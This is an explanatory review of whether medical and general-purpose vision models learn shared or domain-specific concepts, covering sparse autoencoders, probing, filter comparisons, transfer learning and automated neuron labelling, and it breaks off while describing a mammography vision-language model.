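# Domain-specific and shared concepts in medical and general vision models

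## Concepts in vision models and what it means for two models to share one

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into numbers used for tasks such as naming the object in a photograph or estimating the chance that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The network learns to compute these numbers during training, and some of them track properties that people can name, such as the presence of an edge, a wheel, a lung or a plasma cell (a type of immune cell). A property that people can name is called a concept.

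General vision models learn from everyday photographs or broad web images, and medical models learn mainly from medical images. A concept is domain-specific if models represent it well only after training on one kind of image. It is shared if models trained on different kinds of image all represent it. Edges are probably shared and plasma cells are probably domain-specific, but many concepts are harder to classify. This matters in practice because much of what researchers know about how vision models work internally comes from photographs, and that knowledge applies to medical models only to the extent that the two kinds of model have similar concepts.

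### From image to embedding

An image enters a network as a grid of pixel values and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple non-linear step, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights. A unit, also called a neuron, is one of the numbers a layer produces, and its value changes from image to image. The encoder is the part of the model that turns the image into a summary list of numbers, called the embedding. A final prediction layer then uses a weighted sum of these numbers to produce an output such as a disease probability.

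*Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies a typical encoder, a vision transformer with twelve layers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and carries one list of numbers per patch through its layers. An extra list, the CLS token, gathers information about the whole image. In this encoder, the CLS token serves as the image's embedding and contains 384 numbers.

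Encoders usually get their weights by pretraining, a first round of training on a large image collection. The best-known collection is ImageNet, with roughly a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Pretraining can use class labels, captions, or no labels. Without labels, the network might learn to give similar embeddings to two crops of the same picture. A developer can then freeze the encoder and train only a new prediction layer, or continue training the whole network on the intended task (fine-tuning).

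Medical images differ from photographs in ways that could affect which concepts a network learns. Most radiology images are greyscale and taken from a few standard views, so one chest X-ray looks much like another. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) notes that an ImageNet photograph often has one clear subject, whereas a medical image shows a whole region of the body and the diagnosis depends on small local variations. For example, tiny red dots in a photograph of the retina are a sign of diabetic eye disease, and white patches on a chest X-ray are a sign of pneumonia. The tasks are also narrower, with five grades of eye disease in the paper's retinal data compared with 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Pathology images, which show stained tissue under a microscope, are in colour but at a scale unfamiliar from ordinary photographs. The patches in Le and colleagues' study are 224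 pixels wide at a quarter of a micron per pixel, so each is about a twentieth of a millimetre across.

This does not establish which concepts the models share. ImageNet training does not teach a network to distinguish diseased retinas from healthy ones, but the network could still learn to detect small dots because many photographs contain them.

### Why one unit seldom means one thing

The obvious way to look for concepts is to collect the images that give a unit its highest values and see what they have in common. This works well for some units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found units in InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet, that respond to curves at one orientation, and others that respond to dog heads. They also found a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether cats and cars shared some subtle feature, they generated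 images that drive the unit as high as possible, and these showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate features. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

Individual dimensions of medical encoders also mix several concepts. Le and colleagues inspected all 384 dimensions of their pathology embedding by comparing the images with the highest and lowest values on each. Dimension 27 was higher for large cells than for small ones, for purple backgrounds than for red ones, and for cells that were not elongated. Dimension 118 rose with mucin and round structures and fell with fibres. Most of the others also mixed properties of cells, tissue and stain.

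A leading explanation, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Olah and colleagues saw something like this between two layers of InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal across several units that mostly detect dogs. Superposition can work because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can tell their signals apart.

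If that is right, the natural way to represent a concept is as a direction in the embedding, meaning a weighted combination of units. A single unit is a special case of a direction, so comparing two models unit by unit could miss concepts that both have.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network meant to undo superposition. It rewrites each embedding as a few active entries from a large dictionary, and each entry is called a sparse feature. The version below follows *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), with simpler notation.

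Training starts from a frozen vision encoder and a large set of images. Each image yields an embedding *x*, a list of *d* numbers. The sparse autoencoder's own encoder (not to be confused with the vision model's) multiplies *x* by a matrix *E*, adds a constant to each result, and sets negative values to zero:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

The list *z* has *n* numbers, and *n* is much larger than *d*. Le and colleagues used eight times as many, which turned 384 embedding numbers into 3,072 sparse features. A decoder then rebuilds the embedding:

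x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of *D* is a direction in the original embedding space, so the rebuilt embedding is a constant plus the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by that feature's value in *z*.

With so many features on hand, rebuilding *x* would be easy and would teach nobody anything. The useful part is the pressure to do it with few of them. One method adds a penalty to the training loss:

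L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in *z* times a constant λ that the researcher picks. Suppose λ is 0.1, two features are active at 0.6 and 0.2, and the reconstruction error is 0.05. The loss is 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.13. Switching off the weaker feature raises the error to 0.06 but cuts the penalty to 0.06, for a loss of 0.12. Training therefore favours dropping that feature, and a feature that stays active on many images has to capture something that recurs in them. The other common method, top-k, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest values in *z*, setting the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features, which varies from image to image under the L1 penalty.

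The loss doesn't refer to human concepts, so whether the features match any has to be tested. Olson and colleagues did this for DINOv2, a general vision model pretrained without labels. For each feature, they noted which ImageNet classes activated it and found the smallest category containing them all in WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary of English. A feature passed if its classes filled more than 99% of that category. Of 491,520 sparse features across all 40 layers, 479 passed, including features for whales, woodwind instruments and warships in layer 36. Six of the same number of random directions passed, and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original units did. The method therefore finds structure that single units lack, but only about one sparse feature in a thousand passed. The test is strict, and a feature for "striped" would fail it, but sparse features with clear labels are still not typical.

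The dictionary also depends on the images used to train it, on *n*, and on λ or *k*, so failing to find a sparse feature for a concept is weak evidence that the vision model lacks the concept.

### Readable, dedicated, used

The claim that a model "has a concept of heart failure" can mean at least three different things, and studies that reach opposite conclusions about which concepts are domain-specific may be using different meanings.

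A model can have a concept in the sense that the concept is **readable** from its embedding. The standard test is a linear probe, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces to work by Alain and Bengio in 2017. A researcher freezes the encoder, computes embeddings for a set of labelled images, and fits one weight per embedding number so that the weighted sum predicts the label. The researcher then tests the probe on new images. As the survey notes, a more flexible probe may recover information that a linear one misses, so a failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent. In this sense, a concept is domain-specific if a probe on the medical model's embedding clearly outperforms the same probe on the general model's.

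That bar is easier to meet than it looks. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tried to predict patients' self-reported race from the embeddings of several networks with the same design. One network had been trained on X-rays to detect disease, another had been trained only on ImageNet, and a third was untrained, with random weights. Scores are AUCs, the chance that a randomly chosen positive image ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

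| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on chest X-rays for disease | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network had never seen a medical image, yet it did as well as the one trained on X-rays. Even a network with random weights preserved a good part of the signal. The property is therefore shared in the sense that a probe can read it from both trained networks, but much of that result comes from the images and the probe. The random-weights control matters in any probing study because, without it, 0.77 seems like evidence that ImageNet training taught the network something about X-rays. The images also contain more information about race than the probes recovered, since a network that Glocker and colleagues trained on race, sex and disease together scored about 0.17 higher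 on race.

The claim can also mean that one unit, or one sparse feature, is **dedicated** to the concept, so its value follows the concept closely and follows little else. A probe can read the concept from a dedicated unit alone, but a successful probe doesn't show that such a unit exists, because the probe may combine hundreds of units that mean nothing individually. In this sense, a concept is domain-specific if only the medical model has a unit dedicated to it, even if probes work equally well on both models. A study using probes could therefore report that a concept is shared while a study of the same two models using sparse autoencoders reports that it is domain-specific, and both could be correct.

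Saying that a model has a concept can also mean that the model **uses** it, so that changing the concept's trace inside the network changes the output. A network may not use all the information that can be read from it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed this in a vision transformer fine-tuned to count black shapes on a grid. At a chosen layer, they copied a patch's list of numbers from one image's run into another's and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the final layers, a probe on a shape's patch could read the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet copying that patch's numbers did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying the numbers changed the answer from one to two. The study shows that information can be readable without being used, and used without being easily readable, but it tested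 one small network on artificial pictures and doesn't show how often either happens.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six frozen encoders on 230,697 chest X-rays. Four of the encoders were trained on natural images, one on biomedical images with text, and one on chest X-rays. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the embeddings to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. They then subtracted the part of each embedding that a linear fit could predict from one patient attribute, retrained the classifiers, and recorded the fall in AUC. Sex could be predicted from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUC for detecting findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered detection AUC by 0.018,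 the most of any of the 24 attributes.

All six encoders ranked the attributes in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.97 or more between every pair. Kim and colleagues put this down to the data, because attributes that often occur with a finding matter for detecting it, whatever the encoder's pretraining. "Use" here means use by a linear classifier fitted afterwards, which they say does not establish causation. The subtraction was also incomplete, since a small non-linear network could still recover sex from what was left, with an AUC of 0.97.

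Under this third meaning, a concept is domain-specific if removing it changes the medical model's output but not the general model's. The comparison needs care because a general model doesn't output a diagnosis until someone trains a prediction layer for it.

### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis holds that analogous features, and the connections between them, form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues stated it as a deliberately speculative claim. If its strongest form is true, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and use it for every model. If the hypothesis is mostly false, they have to study each important model separately.

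They described their evidence as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for the border between fine and coarse patterns, in several networks trained on ImageNet and in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists later work that found similar representations across architectures, across training with and without labels, and between vision and language models. But its example of models trained on different images is again ImageNet and Places. Photographs of objects and photographs of scenes differ much less from each other than either does from CT scans.

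*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) distinguishes a strong form of the universality hypothesis, in which the same features arise in all models trained in similar ways, from a weak form, in which models share common principles but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features. In the paper's small networks, trained on abstract algebra, the general algorithm recurred while the particular features varied considerably. Weak universality would let an interpretability method carry over from photographs to medical images, but findings about particular units would carry over only under the strong form.

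The broadest recent measurement falls between the two. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, showed 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 vision models. They used 50 dimensions to summarise how each model groups the photographs, then scored each dimension by how closely it recurred in the other models, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Scores ranged from about 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model agree at about 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions fall well short of full agreement. Shared dimensions were also far easier to interpret, as human raters could not make sense of 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal.

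The study does not show that concepts peculiar to medical models are uninterpretable, because its images were all of everyday objects. Among four models that differed only in training images, the one trained on faces alone scored lowest, at 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on varied objects. This may be because narrow training produces unusual concepts, but it may equally be because photographs of objects are a poor way to bring out what a face model has learned. The same doubt would apply to an X-ray model.

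### One detector, two labels

Olah and colleagues warn that two features, such as detectors for fur texture and for dog bodies, can be highly correlated and still be different. A hypothetical medical case shows how easily this can make a concept look domain-specific when it is not.

Suppose a unit detects small bright spots. A researcher shows it four mammograms (X-rays of the breast), two of which contain calcifications, which are calcium deposits that appear as white specks. The researcher then adds two photographs of the night sky and two plain photographs.

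| Probe image | Unit's value | Calcification | Small bright spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram 1 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Mammogram 2 | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| Mammogram 3 | 0.1 | no | no |
| Mammogram 4 | 0.0 | no | no |
| Night sky 1 | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Night sky 2 | 0.8 | no | yes |
| Plain photograph 1 | 0.1 | no | no |
| Plain photograph 2 | 0.0 | no | no |

On the four mammograms alone, the unit's correlation is 0.99 with both "calcification" and "small bright spots", because the two labels coincide on these images. Someone who tested only "calcification" could mistake it for a dedicated medical unit. Over all eight images, the correlation with "calcification" falls to 0.57, while the correlation with "small bright spots" stays at 0.99. The unit is therefore better described as detecting small bright spots, a feature that a general vision model could easily have too.

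The probe images, which are shown to a model to find out what its units respond to, thus determine which labels can be told apart. If a general model has the same bright-spot detector but is shown only photographs, its unit might be labeled "stars", and one shared feature would be recorded as two domain-specific ones. The concept set, the fixed list of words from which labels are chosen, can cause a similar error. If it contains "calcification" but no phrase for bright spots, no labeling procedure, automatic or not, can return the right answer. The scoring may not catch the error either. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found that many common scores for such labels do not change even after massive changes to the concept labels.

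On the same eight images, a true calcification detector could give the mammograms the same values but all four photographs zero, and its correlation with "calcification" would still be 0.99.

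## Learned filters in medical and natural-image networks

A network's weights don't depend on the input, so comparing them avoids the choice of probe images, which affects any comparison of what units respond to. The earliest large comparison of medical and general vision models looked only at weights. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) collected the filters of 647 publicly available networks and measured how much they differ between groups, including groups trained on different kinds of image. Medical models stood out, and Gavrikov and Keuper investigated why in a second paper.

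### From a billion filters to one distance

A filter is a small grid of weights, in this case 3×3. A convolutional network slides the filter across a grid of numbers. At each position, it multiplies the nine weights by the nine numbers beneath them and adds up the products. A filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives a high value wherever the right side is brighter than the left, so it detects vertical edges. The sums form a new grid, called a channel, and the next layer's filters run over channels instead of the image.

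An ordinary convolutional layer has a separate filter for each pair of input and output channels, so a layer with 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 8,192 filters. This is why 647 networks could supply 1,464,797,156 filters. The networks were trained on 71 datasets for 11 kinds of task, and 355 of them were trained on ImageNet.

Gavrikov and Keuper first divided each filter by its largest absolute weight, so that only its shape mattered. They wrote each filter as a row of nine numbers, stacked the rows into a matrix *X*, subtracted the average row, and applied a singular value decomposition:

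X − X̄ = UΣVᵀ

The rows of Vᵀ are nine basis patterns, ordered by how much of the variation among filters each one accounts for. Every filter *f* is then the average filter plus a weighted sum of these patterns:

f = x̄ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c₉v₉

Nine patterns are enough to rebuild any 3×3 filter exactly, so this step loses no information. All the filters now share a basis and differ only in their coefficients *c*.

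For each group of networks and each pattern, the researchers then made a histogram of the coefficients with 70 equal bins. To compare two histograms *P* and *Q*, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which sums P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over the bins. It is zero when the histograms match, but its value depends on which histogram comes first, so they added the two directions together. The overall shift between two groups is

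D = Σᵢ aᵢ [KL(Pᵢ‖Qᵢ) + KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ)]

where aᵢ is the share of the variation that pattern *i* accounts for. Suppose there were only two bins. If one group's filters split evenly between them and the other's split 90 to 10, the two directions come to 0.51 and 0.37, or 0.88 in total. A pattern with 40% of the variation would then add 0.35 to *D*. For comparison, when Gavrikov and Keuper retrained a small network, ResNet-9, on the same photographs from different random starts, *D* stayed below 0.00053.

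### The medical outliers

Networks trained on most categories of image learned similar filters, but those trained on medical images differed. Their histograms had narrow spikes where others had smooth humps, and an extreme share of the filters in the last 80% of their layers were close to zero. An earlier version of the work, *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (2022), covered 391 networks and already listed CT and MRI among the outliers.

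Gavrikov and Keuper suspected that this happened because the networks were too large for their data, rather than because medical training produces domain-specific features even at the level of single filters. Such oversized networks tend to end up with layers of near-zero or near-duplicate filters, and Gavrikov and Keuper had seen the same thing in large networks trained on simple photographs.

*Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?* (2022) plots the medical models separately. There were only 16, all trained on MRI, CT or chest X-rays. The conspicuous spikes in the pooled medical histogram came from three models that share an architecture called CompNet, which separates brain from non-brain in MRI scans. These models dominated the histogram because CompNet has many convolutional layers. Some of those layers contain filters with nearly binary weights. Two possible weights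 allow only 512 different 3×3 filters, so the coefficients cluster at a few values.

Gavrikov and Keuper think the binary filters belong to an autoencoder at the end of CompNet, but the code was too entangled for them to confirm this. MRI itself is probably not the cause, because another brain MRI network in the collection, a UNet, had no such spikes.

They then held the architecture fixed and varied the training images. The filters in UNets for medical scans differed only slightly from those in a UNet that outlines cars, but those in a UNet for seismic data were very different. DenseNet-121 networks trained on chest X-rays differed slightly from one trained on ImageNet. The largest shift among these networks was in another chest X-ray model, trained on data from a pneumonia-detection contest on Kaggle, so switching X-ray datasets changed the filters more than switching from X-rays to photographs.

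The explanation of the spikes is convincing, but the claim that medical filters are otherwise ordinary is less well supported. It rests on a few networks per architecture, none of them trained on pathology slides, retinal photographs or skin lesions, and the paper calls for a larger sample.

### Similar filters, different concepts

Restricting the collection to 3×3 filters also leaves out the 7×7 filters in the first layer of ResNet50, one of the most common networks in medical imaging. *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina, 2023) compares these filters in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and one trained on RadImageNet, a radiology collection of similar size. The ImageNet filters looked more like Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to edges of one orientation and width. The RadImageNet filters were fuzzier,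 perhaps because some radiology images have fewer crisp edges. The comparison was made by eye, using 36 filters from each network.

A more serious limitation is that *D* compares collections of filters and ignores how they connect. Randomly shuffling all of a network's filters would ruin the network, but *D* between the original and shuffled versions would be exactly zero. In a deep layer, the same edge filter could help outline wheels or clumps of cell nuclei, depending on the channel it is applied to.

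Networks with depthwise-separable convolutions show how far the two can come apart. In these networks each input channel Xⱼ gets a single spatial filter Kⱼ, and a separate set of weights *W* mixes the results into output channels:

Yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (Kⱼ ∗ Xⱼ)

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, trained one such network on the man-made objects in ImageNet. They transferred its spatial filters to a new network, kept them frozen, and trained the remaining weights on ImageNet's natural objects. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network that had learned its own filters. When they shuffled the transferred filters across layers before this training, accuracy was still 86.2%.

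In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), the same group replaced each of the 49,632 spatial filters in a large ImageNet network with one of eight patterns, rescaled and shifted by a constant. Without retraining, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.8%, whereas eight random patterns reduced it to 0.09%.

The mixing weights must therefore account for most of the difference between concepts in these networks. Babaiee and colleagues' transfer tests covered food, sketches, pets and flowers but no medical images. Even if medical networks used the same eight patterns, their concepts could still be entirely different from those in natural-image networks.

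### What ImageNet weights give a medical network

Earlier research tested whether features learned from natural images help with medical tasks by comparing networks that start from ImageNet weights with networks that start from random weights. Raghu and colleagues did this on about 250,000 retinal photographs and 223,000 chest X-rays and found that ImageNet weights helped only a little. On the full retinal data, ResNet50 reached an AUC of 96.7% from ImageNet weights and 96.4% from random ones. A network a twentieth of the size reached 95.8% from either starting point.

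Pretraining can also help without transferring any features, because networks learn faster when their initial weights have a suitable scale, as pretrained weights do. To separate this effect from feature transfer, Raghu and colleagues drew new random weights for each layer with the same mean and variance as that layer's ImageNet weights. This preserves the scale of the weights but destroys every learned feature. The table gives ResNet50's AUC on the retinal task, in per cent, for smaller training sets.

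| Starting weights | 10,000 images | 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.3 | 95.3 | 95.9 |
| Random, with ImageNet scale | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| ImageNet | 94.8 | 95.7 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 images, scale alone accounts for 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained. With 100,000 there is hardly any gain left to explain.

To find out which layers matter, the researchers copied ImageNet weights up to a chosen layer, randomised the rest, and counted the training steps needed to reach an AUC of 91%. Copying the first layer gave the largest single speed-up. Gabor filters generated from a formula worked just as well there, so the benefit came from having edge detectors, whether or not they were learned from photographs. But a small network trained on retinal images from scratch developed no obvious Gabor filters, and when it started with ImageNet's filters, training erased some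 of them. A network can evidently grade eye disease without the usual detectors for edges, which are the standard example of a shared concept.

### Measuring the similarity of whole layers

Raghu and colleagues also compared layers directly, using canonical correlation analysis (CCA) on both networks' responses to the same images. CCA finds a weighted sum of units in one layer and a weighted sum in the other that correlate as strongly as possible across the images. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with those before, and averages the correlations. A variant, SVCCA, first drops the directions in which a layer's activations vary little.

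By this measure, ResNet50's first layer changed least when the network trained on retinal images. This is weak evidence of feature reuse, because the first layer also changed little when training started from random weights, which contain no learned features to reuse. A fairer test is whether two runs from the same ImageNet weights end up more alike than two runs from different random weights. In the first layer, the similarity score was 0.865 for the ImageNet runs and 0.647 for the random ones. In the last block, the scores were 0.313 and 0.276. Raghu and colleagues concluded that meaningful reuse is mostly confined to the lowest two stages. Part of the first-layer gap may only reflect the shared starting weights, since that layer changes little during training.

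CCA has a flaw that matters for these comparisons. Because it can stretch any direction freely, it ignores how strongly a layer represents something. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. For layers *X* and *Y*, with one row per image and each column centred on zero, the linear version is

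CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In effect, CKA tabulates how similar each network finds every pair of images, then checks whether the two tables agree. Suppose two layers both track brightness and texture, and the two properties are uncorrelated. In one layer brightness varies ten times as much as texture, and in the other it is the reverse. CCA gives a perfect 1, because rescaling turns one layer into the other. CKA gives about 0.02, because the first layer groups images by brightness and the second by texture.

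Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks with the same architecture from different random starts, then tried to identify each layer's counterpart in the other networks by picking the most similar layer. They were correct 99.3% of the time with CKA and 15.1% with the best version of SVCCA. With CKA, they also found that networks trained on two different sets of small photographs had similar early layers but different late ones.

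This makes one of Juodelyte and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They fine-tuned their ImageNet and RadImageNet networks on seven medical datasets and used CCA to compare them. Even the early layers were no more alike than two layers with random weights, yet the networks made the same mistakes more often than independent ones would. The two networks may reach similar answers through different features, or the low scores may come from CCA, which had failed to match layers between networks trained on identical data. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with CKA.

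### When medical networks reuse features

In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) argued that Raghu and colleagues had studied a special case: convolutional networks trained on plenty of data that looks little like ImageNet. They repeated the three-way comparison of starting weights on five medical datasets and four architectures. Results for two of the architectures appear below. DeiT-S is a vision transformer with fewer built-in assumptions about images than ResNet50. The retinal scores measure agreement with the correct grade, the skin scores are recall, and the X-ray scores are AUCs.

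| Dataset and size | Network | Random | ImageNet scale | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, 3,662 | ResNet50 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Retina, 3,662 | DeiT-S | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| Skin, 25,331 | ResNet50 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| Skin, 25,331 | DeiT-S | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| Chest X-ray, 224,316 | ResNet50 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Chest X-ray, 224,316 | DeiT-S | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |

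ResNet50 gains almost nothing from ImageNet weights on chest X-rays, which matches the earlier finding. On the smaller datasets the weights help a good deal, but hardly any of that gain comes from their scale. The transformer depends on ImageNet weights on every dataset.

Which layers benefit from ImageNet weights also depends on the architecture. Matsoukas and colleagues used ImageNet weights up to a chosen depth and scale-only weights beyond it. On small datasets, ResNet50 improved modestly with each further stage of ImageNet weights. DeiT-S improved sharply over the early layers and then levelled off, and using ImageNet weights in its first five blocks worked about as well as using them in all twelve. They also reset single layers of the fine-tuned networks to their starting values. Networks that had started from ImageNet weights mostly kept working, except when the reset layer was one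 of ResNet50's final layers. This suggests that fine-tuning had changed little of importance in the other layers.

These results don't identify which concepts the networks reused, and some of what carried over may not be a concept at all. The early layers of DeiT-S combined information from both nearby and distant patches with ImageNet weights, but never learned to focus on nearby patches with scale-only weights. Attending to nearby patches is useful for almost any image, but it isn't a nameable property of images.

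*Learning Features, Not Layouts* (2026) compares two transformer designs on breast ultrasound, one that mixes information across channels and one that mixes it across positions. For each design, it uses CKA to compare an encoder pretrained on ImageNet with one trained from scratch. The two encoders were more alike in their early and middle layers in the channel-mixing design, which also gained more from pretraining. The paper reports this as a correlation, not proof that pretrained features were reused. The result is at least as relevant to shared features as to reuse, because one encoder in each pair had not trained on photographs.

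*From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) compares ResNet50 and a small vision transformer on medical tasks after pretraining on photographs, chest X-rays, chest CT or retinal scans. Pretraining on the same type of image as the task helped, but pretraining on a different medical type could do worse than pretraining on ImageNet. The paper suggests one possible reason, which is that further training made the networks forget what they had learned before. Whatever the cause, a feature learned from chest X-rays may be as poorly suited to retinal scans as one learned from photographs, so a concept missing from a general vision model is not necessarily common to medical ones.

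## Naming neurons in mammography models

Transfer experiments can show that features learned from photographs help a medical network, but not which concepts those features track. In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) looked for these concepts by giving each neuron in two networks a name from a fixed list of words and phrases. Both networks use the EfficientNet-B5 convolutional design, but one trained only on ImageNet, while the other trained on ImageNet and then on mammograms. The mammography model received more mammography terms, and Salahuddin and colleagues conclude that domain-specific training substantially improves alignment with mammographic concepts. They may well be right, but their main comparison changes both the network and the labelling tool, and results in their appendix suggest that the choice of tool strongly affects the results.

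### Labels before vision-language models

Network Dissection (2017) was the first method to name units automatically. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled every pixel. According to *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), the method finds the regions where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, then divides the area where they overlap a concept's labelled pixels by the total area the two cover. If the result exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. Early mammography studies used the method to display the image regions that activate a unit, but had experts name the units. *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) did this for four networks. In *DeepMiner* (2018), a radiologist and a medical physicist examined 60 influential units, and at least one of the two recognised a medical phenomenon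 in 45 of the units.

### How CLIP-Dissect labels a neuron

CLIP-Dissect replaces the labelled pixels and the experts with a vision-language model. It was built around CLIP, whose image and text encoders were trained together on image-caption pairs. Training pushed each image's embedding towards its own caption's embedding and away from those of other captions, so CLIP can score how well any phrase fits any image. The model that does this scoring is called the dissector, and the network under study is the target. The method also needs probe images and a concept set, but the images do not need labels.

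The first step involves only the dissector. It turns every probe image *i* into an embedding *I* and every concept *m* into an embedding *T*, and multiplies them to fill a table with one row per image and one column per concept:

P(i, m) = I(i) · T(m)

In the second step, the researcher runs the probe images through only the target and records each neuron's average activation across all positions in each image.

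The third step compares the two records using a score called SoftWPMI, short for soft weighted pointwise mutual information. It first converts each row of the table into probabilities that add up to 1, so that concepts compete for each image:

p(m | i) = exp(10 P(i, m)) / Σⱼ exp(10 P(i, j))

It then measures how well concept *m* fits the images that activate neuron *k* most strongly:

F(k, m) = Πᵢ [1 − w(k, i) + w(k, i) p(m | i)]

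The weight *w* expresses how confidently an image belongs among those that define the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng set it to 0.998 for the neuron's top image, lower it steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and use zero for all others. An image with zero weight contributes a factor of 1 and so has no effect. The final score subtracts the average fit F̄(m) of that concept across all neurons in the layer:

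score(k, m) = log F(k, m) − λ log F̄(m)

The neuron's label is the concept with the highest score. Both papers use λ = 1, which makes the score the logarithm of the ratio of the neuron's fit to the average fit.

Suppose only two images count for a neuron, each with a weight of 1, and the dissector gives "breast" a probability of 0.6 and "calcification" 0.3 for both. Multiplying the probabilities across the two images gives fits of 0.36 for "breast" and 0.09 for "calcification". If the layer's average fits are 0.36 and 0.03, "breast" scores log 0.36 − log 0.36 = 0 and "calcification" scores log 0.09 − log 0.03 = 1.1. The neuron is labeled "calcification", although "breast" fits the images better. Without the subtraction, a phrase that fits every mammogram could become the label of every neuron.

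Under this formula, the scores also depend heavily on the dissector. If it gave every image the same probabilities, every neuron would score zero for every concept, regardless of what the target had learned.

### How well the labels work on photographs

Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit corresponds to a known class. With ImageNet photographs as probes and the 1,000 class names as concepts, 95.0% of labels were correct. Accuracy fell to 46.2% with probes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The network and the dissector were the same in both tests, so the drop is due entirely to the change in probe images.

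CIFAR-100 contains no dogs, yet the method found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units. This is useful when the probe images don't cover every concept, but it means a label can name something that appears in none of them.

Hidden units have no known correct label, so two evaluators compared the labels of randomly chosen hidden units with each unit's top ten images. They gave an average score of 0.655, where 1 means a good match and 0 a poor one. Some of the errors resemble the bright-spot example above. One unit that probably detects stripes received the label "zebra", and another that probably detects blue received "underwater".

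The labels can also change when the probe images change only slightly. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) resampled the probe set 100 times with replacement. Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, which also tended to choose more abstract words, such as "fostering".

Oikarinen and Weng warn that the method works well only on images and concepts that the dissector handles well. For a specialised field, they suggest a CLIP-like model trained for that field.

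### A dissector and a concept set for mammography

*Mammo-CLIP* (Ghosh, Poynton and colleagues, 2024) presents such a model for mammography. Ghosh and colleagues took an EfficientNet-B5 image encoder pretrained on ImageNet and a BioClinicalBERT text encoder pretrained on biomedical text, and trained them together on 25,355 screening mammograms and their radiology reports from Pittsburgh. The version that Salahuddin and colleagues used was also trained on VinDr-Mammo, a public Vietnamese collection of 20,000 images. VinDr-Mammo has no reports, so Ghosh and colleagues generated them by inserting the recorded findings into sentences written by a radiologist.

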